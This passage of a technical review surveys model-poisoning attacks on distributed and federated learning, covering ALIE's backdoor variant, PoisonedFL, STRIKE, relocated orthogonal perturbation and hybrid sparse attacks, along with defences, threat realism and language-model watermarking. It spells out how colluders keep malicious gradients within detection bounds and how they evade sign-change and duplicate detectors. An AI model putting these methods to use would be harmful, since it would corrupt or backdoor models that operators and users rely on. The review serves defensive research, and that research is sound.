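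### Teaching the model a chosen mistake

*A Little Is Enough* itself contains the first such refinement. The colluders plant a backdoor in the model, which then works normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. Baruch and colleagues considered this more useful to an attacker than ruining the model, because an operator who sees training fail will look for the cause, for example by blocking groups of workers and watching the effect.

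The colluders start from the mean μ of their own parameters and train the model on backdoor examples with the loss

Loss = α · (error on the backdoor examples) + (1 − α) · Σₖ ((vₖ − μₖ)/(zσₖ))²,

where v is the vector they will send. The second term is small while each coordinate stays within z standard deviations of the mean, and it grows quickly outside that range. Afterwards, the colluders move any coordinate that is still outside μₖ ± zσₖ back to the edge. A large α teaches the backdoor faster but drives more coordinates to the edge, so they use the smallest value that works.

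A small shift can achieve this because it moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the backdoor error, so the effects add up. Suppose the gradient of that error has a million coordinates of similar size and mixed signs. The total effect is then about a thousand times as large as if every parameter shifted the same way, since the effects would then mostly cancel.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 12 colluders among 51 workers and z = α = 0.2. Without an attack, accuracy was 96.1% on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10. One version of the attack aimed to make the model misclassify a single training image. It succeeded more than 95% of the time and lowered accuracy by less than one point on MNIST and at most 5.4 points on CIFAR-10. The other version aimed to make the model classify any image with a bright square in the corner as class 0.

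| Rule | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST backdoor success | CIFAR-10 backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96.0% | 59.1% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 52.5% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 84.3% |

The backdoor failed against plain averaging on CIFAR-10, judged against a model unaffected by the square, which would put roughly a tenth of the images in class 0. Averaging reduces a shift of 0.2σ from 12 of 51 workers to less than 0.05σ. However, averaging gave no protection in an MNIST test with z = 1 and α = 0.5, where the backdoor worked on every image and accuracy on normal images was still 95.6%. The CIFAR-10 model loses more accuracy, but someone training on a new task may not know what accuracy to expect.

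### As far as honest distances allow

ALIE's formula for z uses only the number of workers and the number of colluders. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020) instead solved an optimisation problem to find the malicious gradients that move the current round's aggregate farthest from its value without the attack. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, describe this as the first optimisation framework that an attacker can tailor to any aggregation rule. However, the attacker must know which rule the server uses.

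Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) proposed two attacks, min-max and min-sum, that don't require this knowledge. The colluders send

u = ḡ + γp,

where ḡ is the average honest gradient and p is a fixed direction, such as the vector of honest standard deviations that ALIE uses. In each round they choose the largest γ that satisfies a condition on distances:

- min-max: the distance from u to the farthest honest gradient is no greater than the largest distance between two honest gradients;
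- min-sum: the sum of the distances from u to all honest gradients is no greater than the largest such sum for any honest gradient.

With Gaussian noise in many dimensions, both conditions allow nearly the same shift. If S is the total noise variance, two honest gradients are about √(2S) apart, and a vector shifted from the mean by z standard deviations per coordinate is about √((1 + z²)S) from each of them. Both attacks therefore use a z of about 1, whereas the corrected ALIE formula gives a limit of only 0.28 for 10 colluders among 51 workers. When workers hold different kinds of data, a few unusual honest gradients raise both attacks' limits, so the colluders can shift their vector farther.

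In *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (2024, revised March 2026), Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues measured how the size of the shift affects ALIE. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them colluding. Accuracy without an attack was 88.5%. The table gives the accuracy under attack and, in brackets, how much of the malicious input got through the defence. For the median, this is the share of coordinates in which the colluders' value was the median. For Multi-Krum, it is the share of the colluders' gradients that the rule kept, and for the trimmed mean and Bulyan, the share of their individual values that was kept.

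| z | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45.4% (66%) | 72.7% (99.9%) | 55.8% (100%) | 47.1% (73%) |
| 0.5 | 39.4% (14%) | 36.4% (98%) | 45.2% (100%) | 47.4% (60%) |
| 1 | 48.3% (0%) | 47.9% (63%) | 45.3% (100%) | 32.8% (29%) |
| 1.5 | 47.5% (0%) | 45.1% (25%) | 87.4% (0%) | 86.5% (0%) |

These results fit the earlier calculations. The median never outputs the colluders' value at z = 1 or more, yet accuracy stays below 50% because values on one side shift the median however far away they are. For Krum with 5 colluders among 25 workers, the idealised limit is z = 1.25, and Multi-Krum accepts every malicious gradient at z = 1 and none at z = 1.5. Min-max and min-sum stop just below this limit.

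Direct comparisons between these attacks and ALIE have given conflicting results. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested seven defences on three datasets divided unevenly among the workers. ALIE lowered accuracy more than min-max in 15 of the 21 cases and more than min-sum in 14, often by small margins. Xie, Fang and Gong found the opposite with 1,200 honest workers and 240 colluders, a tenth of whom took part in each round. The next table gives the error rates they reported on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 90%.

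| Rule | No attack | ALIE | Fang | Min-max | Min-sum | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 34.6% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 90.0% |
| Median | 34.5% | 34.3% | 52.0% | 54.6% | 46.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 35.2% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 49.0% | 90.0% |

ALIE, with z fixed at 0.74, had almost no effect here. The ranking evidently depends on the training set-up, and neither comparison shows that one attack is stronger in general.

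### Holding one direction for the whole run

The last column shows PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie, Fang and Gong introduced. At the start of training, the attacker draws a random vector s with an entry of +1 or −1 for every parameter, and never changes it. The goal is to

maximise ‖Σₜ Gₜ‖ subject to sign(Σₜ Gₜ) = s,

where Gₜ is the server's update in round t. Since the colluders can't see future rounds, they try in each round to make the current update as large as possible with the signs in s. They send smaller vectors when the model stops moving in that direction, since the server is then probably discarding them. The attacker needs only the successive versions of the model, which the server sends to every worker anyway.

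PoisonedFL pushes the model in a random direction, s, that has nothing to do with the task. A trained network that moves far enough in a random direction predicts no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, six different choices of s all produced errors above 80% against three defences. Across five datasets and eight defences, PoisonedFL caused a higher error than every other attack in 32 of 40 cases. On CIFAR-10, it defeated six of the eight defences with only 5% as many colluders as honest workers.

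Xie, Fang and Gong argue that earlier attacks fail because their pushes cancel across rounds. They tested this on MNIST with the trimmed mean by counting how many coordinates of the malicious vector changed sign between rounds. Under Fang and colleagues' attack, about 10% changed sign in most of the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error was high. In roughly the last 1,500 rounds, more than 40% changed sign and the model recovered. For MPAF, an earlier attack that pushes the model towards a fixed random model, the rate was always above 35%. If each coordinate's sign flips independently with probability 0.4 each round, 1,000 pushes of equal size typically move a parameter only as far as 39 pushes in one direction would, compared with 95 if the probability is 0.1.

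Changing sign doesn't always make an attack less effective. An attack that opposes the gradient has to change sign when the gradient does, and in a bowl-shaped loss it can hold a parameter away from the minimum on either side. Frequent sign changes may also be a result of the model settling, not only the reason it recovers.

The claim also does not fit ALIE, whose shift has the same sign in every round by design. Xie, Fang and Gong did not report ALIE's flipping rate. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) measured the cosine similarity between ALIE's shifts in successive rounds, where 1 means the same direction. On CIFAR-10 with similar data on every worker, the similarity averaged 0.94 without momentum, 0.995 at β = 0.9 and 0.999 at β = 0.99. In a more direct test from the same paper, against the trimmed mean, the colluders reversed the sign of the shift every round. The model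 converged normally, whereas ordinary ALIE disrupted training. This is good evidence that ALIE works by adding up small shifts over many rounds, since the two versions differ only in whether the shift keeps its sign.

It remains unclear why ALIE did so little in Xie, Fang and Gong's experiments. If there are many workers, a sixth of them collude and the noise is Gaussian, malicious values on one side of the mean can move the median by at most 0.25σ. Shifting those values by 0.74σ is enough to reach that limit, so ALIE and PoisonedFL should move the median equally far in each round. Yet on Purchase, a dataset of shopping habits, the model trained with the median ended up 28 times as far from its starting point under PoisonedFL as under ALIE. Cancellation between rounds cannot explain this gap if ALIE's shifts were as consistent as in the other paper, and the size of the malicious vectors cannot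 explain it if the noise is Gaussian.

None of the eight defences tested against PoisonedFL used worker momentum or kept a running total of each worker's gradients. A fixed direction should stand out in such a total. Xie, Fang and Gong did test a detector that flags workers whose signs change too little, and it caught the original attack. When the colluders flipped about 8% of their signs at random in each round, the detector stopped working and the model still failed. This suggests that honest workers' signs were also very stable, perhaps because each worker trained on the same small dataset in every round. If workers drew fresh batches from a large common dataset, their signs would probably change much more often, and the detector might still catch colluders who flipped 8% of theirs.

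A second detector looked for workers that sent nearly identical gradients, and the colluders evaded it by adding different noise to each copy. Shrinking the model's total movement at the end of training lowered the error but did not restore a useful model, because the movement's direction was still random.

### Using the clipping centre against the server

Centred clipping, which limits how far each worker can move the previous round's aggregate, did well against the attacks of 2019. But the colluders can work out the previous aggregate from two successive models and the step size, so they know where the clipping centre is. In addition, clipping depends only on how far a vector is from the centre and ignores its direction. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* combines these weaknesses in an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation. Against centred clipping, the colluders send

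u = v + zp,

where v is the centre and p is a vector of length 1 at right angles, or nearly so, to the previous aggregate. They form p from an equal shift of every parameter by removing the part that lies along a reference vector close to that aggregate. In a large model this changes the shift very little, so the direction stays nearly constant from round to round, as in ALIE.

Honest vectors contain noise and can lie farther from the centre than the malicious ones. At β = 0.9 and a clipping radius of τ = 1, the malicious vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the centre, compared with 0.07 for the honest average. A server that checked for vectors with an unusual direction would therefore flag the honest workers first.

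In tests where 5 of 25 workers colluded and all workers held similar data, the attack lowered the accuracy of centred clipping at β = 0.99 by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100. On Fashion-MNIST the drop was only 5% to 7%. The attack caused these losses even though averaging this heavy should leave little noise to conceal the colluders.

A simple calculation explains why momentum didn't help. Suppose the honest vectors are all within τ of the current centre v, so the server clips none of them, and a fifth of the workers send v + τp in every round. These workers push the centre in the direction p while the honest vectors pull it back, and the two balance when the centre is τ/4 from the honest average. Momentum shrinks the honest noise but doesn't change this distance. If τ is much smaller than the honest noise, the same calculation puts the centre 0.26 times the total noise from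 the honest average, so momentum does reduce the bias.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi's theorem sets the radius τ in proportion to the spread of the honest vectors, so τ should be smaller when averaging is heavier. The experiments used τ = 0.1 and τ = 1 at every β, so they show that a fixed radius is risky but do not contradict the theorem. A small radius can also hurt training when nobody attacks. At τ = 0.1, centred clipping failed to train a good CIFAR-10 model when workers had very different data and momentum was heavy.

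Attackers may not need to move the attack to the centre either. Özfatura and colleagues tested ordinary ALIE against centred clipping with τ = 1. Accuracy was 82% at z = 0.25, 66% at 0.5 and 50% at 1. Clipping shortened the larger shifts without changing their direction much, and the cosine similarity between successive rounds rose from 0.82 to 0.97. Centred clipping's earlier success against ALIE may therefore have depended partly on a small z.

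*Byzantines can also Learn from History* also proposes a defence, sequential centred clipping. The server divides the workers into small groups, choosing members that differ in how closely their vectors match the centre. It clips the average of the first group, uses the result as the centre for the second group, and so on. The colluders cannot predict the later centres because the server chooses the groups partly at random. With β = 0.9, accuracy on CIFAR-10 came close to its level without an attack. However, the first group is still clipped around the old centre, and several of ALIE's vectors can land in the same group, which weakens the protection. The tests did not include attacks designed for the new defence.

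### Workers that change sides

Momentum and running totals both rely on the assumption that the same workers collude throughout. An attacker who can take over different workers at different times can exploit the server's memory of past updates.

Suppose an attacker controls 10 of 50 workers at any moment, and all workers send running averages of their gradients. Each controlled worker adds one enormous false gradient to its average, and the attacker then moves on to ten other workers. The first ten are honest again, but their averages still contain the false gradient, which takes 44 rounds to fade to a hundredth of its size at β = 0.9 and 458 rounds at β = 0.99. After two such moves, 30 of the 50 averages are false, although the attacker never controlled more than 10 workers at once, and no aggregation rule can be relied on when most of its inputs are false.

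The attack requires the false gradient to enter the stored average. If the attacker only alters a worker's messages and the worker still keeps a correct average, the damage stops as soon as the attacker leaves.

Comparing workers' running totals can fail to expose an attack even when no one sends an enormous gradient. If all 50 workers take equal turns sending the ALIE vector with z = 1, each worker's total shifts by the same average of 0.2 standard deviations per round, so no worker stands out.

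Dorfman, Yehya and Levy designed their method for attacks in which the group of colluding workers changes during training. It occasionally uses very large batches to reduce noise within a round instead of across rounds, so a worker that has become honest again does not carry over false gradients from earlier rounds.

### Hiding among honest workers who disagree

Liu and colleagues exploit differences between the workers' data. They observed that honest gradients are often skewed, with many in a dense group on one side of the average and fewer far away on the other. Robust rules tend to favour gradients in dense groups, so the colluders submit gradients that fall within one.

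Suppose six honest workers send 0 and two others send 5, so the honest average is 1.25. Two colluders also send 0, so the server receives eight identical values and two that differ. If it must tolerate two colluders, the eight matching values could all be honest, so any rule with a finite robustness coefficient has to output 0. The colluders have made the server ignore two honest workers without sending an unusual value. The squared error is a third of the honest variance, which is the lower limit, m/(n − 2m), for any rule.

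The STRIKE attack applies this idea to large models in two stages. The colluders first measure the direction from the average honest gradient to the coordinate-wise median. This direction usually points towards the dense group, and they select the n − 2m honest gradients that lie farthest along it. They then send the average of the selected gradients, shifted further away from the overall average. The shift is a multiple of the selected gradients' standard deviation in each coordinate, as in ALIE. The largest distance between any two of the selected gradients limits the size of the shift, as in min-max.

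Liu and colleagues compared STRIKE with six earlier attacks. Each table entry gives the model's accuracy under the most damaging earlier attack, followed by its accuracy under STRIKE. ImageNet-12 is a small subset of a large photograph collection, and FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters. DnC is a defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed alongside their attacks.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-12 | FEMNIST |
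|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.6% → 42.9% | 52.7% → 27.2% | 62.1% → 22.1% |
| Median | 49.2% → 48.3% | 51.4% → 43.0% | 58.4% → 55.2% |
| Centred clipping | 51.0% → 50.7% | 11.4% → 8.3% | 72.1% → 18.9% |
| DnC | 60.8% → 59.2% | 59.8% → 53.4% | 75.4% → 17.6% |

STRIKE gave the lowest accuracy in all 21 combinations of defence and dataset. Its advantage over other attacks is often smaller than the variation between runs on CIFAR-10, but very large for most defences on FEMNIST. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gradients are more skewed on ImageNet-12 and FEMNIST. Centred clipping did very badly on ImageNet-12 under every attack, possibly because its settings were unsuitable for the dataset.

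Nearest neighbour mixing, which averages each gradient with its closest neighbours before aggregation, did not stop STRIKE. On ImageNet-12, accuracy with mixing fell to about 40% under STRIKE but stayed above 53% under the three other attacks in that test. This is not surprising, because mixing also relies on dense groups. STRIKE's advantage over earlier attacks shrinks as the workers' data become more alike, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be limited when the data are identically distributed.

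### Pushing a few sensitive weights harder

The hybrid sparse attack of Özfatura and colleagues varies the size of the push from one parameter to another. Most parameters receive the small ALIE shift, and a few sensitive ones receive a larger shift of 1.5 standard deviations. The malicious vector is the honest average minus

(z₁ for most parameters, z₂ for the sensitive ones) × σₖ in each coordinate k.

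The colluders choose the sensitive weights using ideas from network pruning, which looks for a small subset of weights that can preserve most of a network's performance. They always include certain parts, such as bias parameters, that pruning methods usually leave alone because small changes there do a lot of harm.

The larger shift adds little to the distances that Krum measures. With 5 colluders among 25 workers, the ALIE formula gives a shift of z₁ = 0.25 standard deviations. If the colluders shift half a percent of the weights by 1.5 instead, the whole vector is as far from the honest average as if they had shifted every coordinate by 0.27. The larger shift is also not extreme within one coordinate, since about 13% of Gaussian values lie more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean.

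In tests against eight defences, the hybrid attack reduced accuracy to as little as 15.5% when the workers' data were similar and 9.2% when they differed. Random subsets of weights worked about as well as carefully chosen ones when the subset was fairly large, but poorly when it was very small. The network's structure therefore seems to matter mainly when the attacker concentrates the larger shift on very few weights. A second version recalculates z₁ in every round with the min-sum condition. The main tests assume that colluders can predict the honest gradients, but the attack was at least as strong in a separate test where they used only their own data.

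## How much damage do these attacks do under realistic conditions?

Published tests often let the attacker control 20% to 48% of a few dozen workers. In other settings, the damage depends on how many workers the attacker can take over, what it knows about the honest gradients, how noisy those gradients are, and whether the server has clean data of its own.

### The attacker's share of the workers

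Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that such large shares are unrealistic in federated learning, where the training data stay on users' phones or inside institutions. Google, where two of the four authors worked, trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break their security, rent a large botnet, or hijack a popular app, then evade malware detection and keep up with changes in the training code. Anyone with that much access could profit more directly from stolen passwords or ransomware. An insider might control 10% or more of the phones, but would probably control the server as well.

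One simulation study put the practical limit on compromised workers at 0.01% for attackers who alter gradients and 0.1% for attackers who can only falsify data. It simulated 1,000 to 34,000 workers, of which the server selected 25 to 50 per round. The attacks included ALIE and a new one that increases the loss on honest data and then scales the result to get past the server's aggregation rule. Within the practical limits, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point on any of three datasets when the server used Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or norm-bounding, which shortens any update above a set length and then takes a plain average.

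The Gaussian calculation for the median agrees with this result. If 20% of the workers collude, they can shift the median by 0.32σ per coordinate, but 5% can shift it by only 0.066σ and 0.1% by about 0.0013σ. With 50 workers per round, the median's noise is about 0.18σ. The drift from a constant bias equals the accumulated noise after about 7 rounds if 5% collude, 20,000 if 0.1% do, and two million if 0.01% do. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran the strongest attack on each rule for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% colluding. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm-bounding lost less than 5 points.

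Original Krum could be an exception because it outputs a single gradient, so honest workers do not dilute a malicious gradient when Krum selects it. With 0.1% of workers colluding and 50 workers per round, a colluder is present in about 5% of rounds. If Krum selected the colluder's gradient each time, and that gradient was shifted by nearly one standard deviation, the average bias would be almost 0.05σ, far more than the median's. Shejwalkar and colleagues left Krum out of their attack tests because it performs badly. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 workers holding different data, it reached 46.9% accuracy without any attack, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

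The paper's most surprising claim is that even plain averaging "converges with high accuracy" when few workers collude. With 0.01% of workers altering gradients, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase. The paper gives inconsistent results for FEMNIST, reporting a fall from 83.4% to 73.4% in its introduction but a loss of about 2 points in a later section.

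These figures are the highest accuracy each model reached during training, which makes the claim about averaging doubtful. A single colluder can ruin a plain average the first time the server selects it. With 50 workers per round and 0.01% colluding, the server selects a colluder about once in 200 rounds, so the reported accuracy may come from before the first malicious update. An operator who saved earlier versions and had clean test data could go back to the best one, but training would not have converged. The case for norm-bounding and the other robust rules is stronger because the 5,000-round test tracked their accuracy over time.

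### Small groups of institutions

In a group of ten hospitals or banks, one compromised member is already 10% of the workers, so the argument about phones does not carry over. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the attack unlikely, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. An outsider would have to stay inside a bank's systems throughout training, and a dishonest member would risk criminal liability. They did not test altered gradients in this setting. If an attacker did get in, the few honest members' gradients would do little to dilute the altered ones.

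Later papers have not generally used smaller groups of attackers. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) say that they focus on institutions such as hospitals and financial firms. One of their main demonstrations has 200 workers, 40% of them malicious, which would mean 80 dishonest or compromised institutions. Such a test helps find where a defence breaks, but it gives little indication of the likely damage.

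### Replies to the critique

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *SoK* that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered only altered gradients and small groups of colluders. The first objection is wrong because the earlier paper also tested falsified data. The second is only partly right because that paper tested colluding groups of up to 10% of participants. At 10% on FEMNIST, the attacks did more damage to the trimmed mean than to norm-bounding. This fits the finding in *A Little Is Enough* that plain averaging can withstand ALIE better than rules that discard honest gradients.

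Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that the danger may have been overstated, but argue that a server rarely knows which attack to expect or how many workers collude. In their case studies, every existing defence failed against at least one attack. They propose a server that switches between rules, and an attack on that server that does 5% to 15% more damage than earlier ones. However, they assume that attackers can see every honest worker's data, the kind of assumption that Shejwalkar and colleagues criticise.

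PoisonedFL is a better answer to the critique, because it needs no knowledge of honest gradients and defeated most defences with one colluder for every twenty honest workers. That share of colluders is still about 50 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for attacks that falsify data, and nearly 500 times their limit for attacks that alter gradients.

### What the colluders know

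ALIE needs only the colluders' own data, but the quality of their estimates depends on how much data they have. Consider a lone colluder facing Krum when the honest noise is Gaussian and the model is large. If it estimates the honest mean from k gradients, its squared distance to an honest gradient is (1 + 1/k + z²) times the total noise variance S, compared with 2S between two honest gradients. It can win only if

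z² < 1 − 1/k.

Setting k = 1 allows no shift, while k = 10 allows z up to 0.95. A hijacked phone with a few examples is therefore poorly suited to running ALIE unless other hijacked phones send it their data or gradients. HIDRA, the attack on filters, also did less than half as much damage on CIFAR-10 when the colluders saw only their own gradients.

Attacks tuned to a particular aggregation rule depend on the attacker knowing which rule the server uses, but ALIE does not. Many servers publish their training method, however, and an attacker can try the common rules in turn.

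### Batch size, data and the number of workers

When all workers draw from the same data, larger batches reduce the gradient noise, so the colluders can add less bias without being detected. On a bowl-shaped loss, going from 32 examples per worker to 1,024 would divide the excess loss from the bias by 32. Many published tests use small batches: Karimireddy, He and Jaggi used 32 images per worker, Zhang and colleagues 64, and Malinovsky and colleagues 128. Their results could overstate the danger to a run with much larger batches.

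Larger batches do not remove the disagreement between workers' gradients that comes from different data. Zhang and colleagues measured how such differences affect accuracy on MNIST when workers send one gradient per round. Averaged over the defences, accuracy under ALIE was 88.7% when all workers held similar data and 31.6% when the mix of digits differed between workers. Under IPM, it was 67.3% and 42.1%, respectively. Without an attack, the same change in data lowered accuracy only from 96.9% to 93.7%, so the attacks account for most of the difference.

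Adding workers doesn't protect the median or the trimmed mean if the colluding share stays the same. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise found that the number of workers selected per round had no noticeable effect, except with plain averaging, where selecting more workers makes a round more likely to include a colluder. In practice, the number of workers matters mainly because an attacker has to control more of them to reach a given share.

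Workers in federated learning often take several training steps before they report back. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all gradient attacks are weaker in this case, but in their MNIST runs where workers held similar data, average accuracy under ALIE was 88.7% with one step per round and only 53.1% with several. The number of colluders may also have differed between these runs, so the comparison does not show which way of training is safer.

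### Comparisons under one protocol

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Workers held either similar or different data and took either one or several steps per round, which gave 2,040 combinations. Some runs had 24 colluders among 50 workers, and others had 4 among 20. In a separate MNIST test, raising the colluding share from 10% to 48% cut accuracy by a further 15% when colluders sent random noise, 35% when they reversed their gradients, and 31% under Fang and colleagues' attack.

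Their main tables average each attack over all the defences, so it is hard to tell how much an attack harms a particular rule. An average of 50% can mean that every defence lost half its accuracy, or that half failed completely while the rest were unaffected. Random noise and reversed gradients ranked among the strongest attacks overall, perhaps because they ruin the weakest defences. That ranking does not show that they are more dangerous than ALIE to the median or Krum.

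The software library *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) takes a more demanding approach. In each round, it tries a range of sizes for the ALIE or IPM vector and sends the one that moves the aggregate farthest from the honest average. It also reports a defence's result under whichever attack hurts it most. In one example with 10 honest workers, two colluders and very different data across workers, the trimmed mean did well against the tuned version of ALIE but poorly against two other attacks, so testing only ALIE would have overstated its robustness.

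The library can still underestimate the damage in two ways. It tunes the attack to cause the largest error in a single round, but a smaller error in the same direction every round may do more harm over a whole run. It also records the highest accuracy reached during training, so a model that learns well and then collapses still scores well.

The next table compares CIFAR-10 results from several papers.

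| Source | Model | n | m | Rule | Worker momentum | Attack | Accuracy without → with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues | 7-layer network | 51 | 10 | Krum | none | ALIE, z = 1 | 59.6% → 20% |
| Xie, Fang and Gong | image classifier | 1,440 | 240 | median | none | ALIE, z = 0.74 | 65.5% → 65.7% |
| Xie, Fang and Gong | image classifier | 1,440 | 240 | median | none | PoisonedFL | 65.5% → 10.0% |
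| Malinovsky and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 25 | 5 | geometric median | β = 0.9 | shift of 0.45σ | 88.0% → 74.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | probably 20 | probably 4 | average over defences | optimiser momentum of 0.9 | ALIE | 74.7% → 74.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | probably 20 | probably 4 | average over defences | optimiser momentum of 0.9 | IPM | 74.7% → 69.5% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | image classifier | 1,000 | 0.01% | plain average | none | unlimited update | 86.6% → 82.9% |

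ALIE reduced the model's accuracy by two thirds in the first test but had almost no effect in two others. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results on CIFAR-10 to the formula for z, which they say gives values too small for that dataset. But the formula doesn't depend on the dataset. It gives 1.43 for 24 colluders among 50 workers and 0.16 for 4 among 20. The paper's illustration of the CIFAR-10 data shows 20 workers, so those runs probably had 4 colluders. ALIE's apparent weakness on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the number of colluders.

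The small z cannot fully explain the gap. Özfatura and colleagues also had a fifth of the workers colluding, and a shift of only 0.25 standard deviations lowered accuracy by at least 15 points under each of four rules. The training schedule may account for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues cut the step size to a hundredth of its value halfway through training, and did so again four fifths of the way through, so a steady bias had little effect on the model after the midpoint. But no experiment has isolated the effect of the schedule, and ALIE's weak result in Xie, Fang and Gong's tests remains unexplained.

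### Clean data at the server

A server with trustworthy data can use it to check workers' gradients instead of relying on the majority of workers. FLTrust, for example, computes a gradient on the server's data and gives more weight to workers whose gradients point in a similar direction. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST tests, where workers had different data and took one step per round, FLTrust's accuracy averaged 88.3% across the attacks on gradients, compared with 52.3% for the median and 47.0% for plain averaging. Its advantage over the median was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 69.3% to 61.0%.

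In *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026), the server tests each gradient by taking a trial step and measuring the change in loss on its own sample of clean data. It increases the weight of workers whose gradients reduce this loss and ignores the other gradients for that round. The method can work with a single reliably honest worker, whereas the median and Krum need an honest majority. The server must evaluate the model once for every worker in every round.

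Such a test should catch IPM quickly, since a reversed gradient raises the loss. ALIE is harder to catch because a step along its vector usually still lowers the loss. If the loss curves equally in all directions and z is below 1, a trial step with the ALIE vector reduces the loss at least as much as one with a typical honest gradient. The colluders would then receive full weight early in training. As the true gradient shrinks, the shift starts to raise the loss and the server rejects it, so the test limits how far the attack can go but doesn't stop it from the start.

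The server's sample also has to resemble the workers' data. Molodtsov and colleagues prove a convergence bound for convex losses with two extra error terms, one that reflects how much the honest workers' data differ and one that is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the server's sample. They point out that some earlier methods needed a representative sample from every worker, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the data private. A company that trains on public text or images can obtain a clean sample much more easily.

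### Language models

The most relevant language-model evidence comes from *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026), in which the workers have a different aim. They are data owners who jointly fine-tune a language model and want to be able to prove later that the model used their data. They train on text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a test can detect in the finished model. Here the server is the adversary and uses robust aggregation to remove the watermark.

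Earlier watermarks survived plain averaging and two older filters, but RandEigen, the fast filter that had withstood HIDRA, removed most of them. Shrinking the watermarked updates to fit within RandEigen's error bound did not solve the problem, because RandEigen always filters at least once and can discard a small update in an unusual direction. Huang and colleagues' method, CAMOMARK, instead adjusts the numerical representation of the input text until its gradient resembles an estimate of a normal gradient. The remaining signal is weak in each round but consistent, so it accumulates over rounds.

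The method was tested on models from the Pythia, Qwen and LLaMA families. On Qwen, with 3.3% of the data watermarked, the test gave a p-value of 0.018, meaning a signal this strong would appear by chance in about 2% of models that had never seen the data. With 13.3% watermarked, the p-value was about 5 in 100 billion. The watermarking workers acted independently and knew neither the honest gradients nor the details of the server's aggregation rule.

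This confirms that a small, steady bias can survive a strong filter throughout a language model's fine-tuning, but it does not show that such a bias could ruin the model. The data owners wanted the model to remain useful, and a statistical test can detect changes far too slight to affect its answers. The result is probably more comparable to a backdoor, which also needs only a limited change in behaviour, than to a general loss of accuracy.

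Huang and colleagues also report that several filters cannot achieve their strong guarantees on large language models, because finding the direction of largest variance among so many parameters takes too much computation. A server with few workers could avoid this computation by using inner products between their gradients, but the report is still a reason to test defences on large models before relying on results from small image classifiers.

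### Training runs open to outsiders

Some projects let volunteers or paid participants contribute computers to a training run over the internet. The argument that large colluding groups are unrealistic is weaker for these projects, because Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts, whereas the operator of an open run may accept machines from strangers. In a run with 176 workers, one machine is 0.6% of the total, and an attacker with 35 machines controls about a fifth.

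In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to 176 workers. A model that large does not fit on a typical participant's machine, so each worker holds only some of its layers. Workers send intermediate results forward to those holding the next layers and gradients back to those holding the previous ones. The median and Krum cannot check these messages because workers with different layers compute different things. A false value can also spread through later layers and make honest workers appear malicious.

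SENTINEL places trusted machines between the groups of layers. Each keeps a running average of past messages and flags a worker whose message differs too much from it. The system bans a worker after five moderate violations or one extreme one, and clears a violation after 100 clean steps. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, it caught the most harmful attacks more often than weak ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that workers that escape detection have a negligible effect on convergence.

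One of the attacks tested takes its idea from ALIE but adds noise with random signs instead of a constant shift. This noise largely cancels over many rounds, so the test leaves out the constancy that makes ALIE effective. A constant shift just below the detection threshold would also enter the running average and gradually move the standard used to judge later messages. The design also depends on trusted machines between the layers, honest workers for the first and last layers, and an initial period without attackers.

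*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov and colleagues, 2022) includes language-model pretraining under attack, in a setting where every worker can hold the whole model. Its defense relies on checking the workers' computations. These checks could catch a colluder whose gradient looks entirely normal, because they test whether the worker calculated it correctly. Molodtsov and colleagues note that the method still needs an honest majority.

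These papers document small-bias attacks only in experiments, not on real training runs. This is only weak evidence that no real run has been attacked, because Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%.
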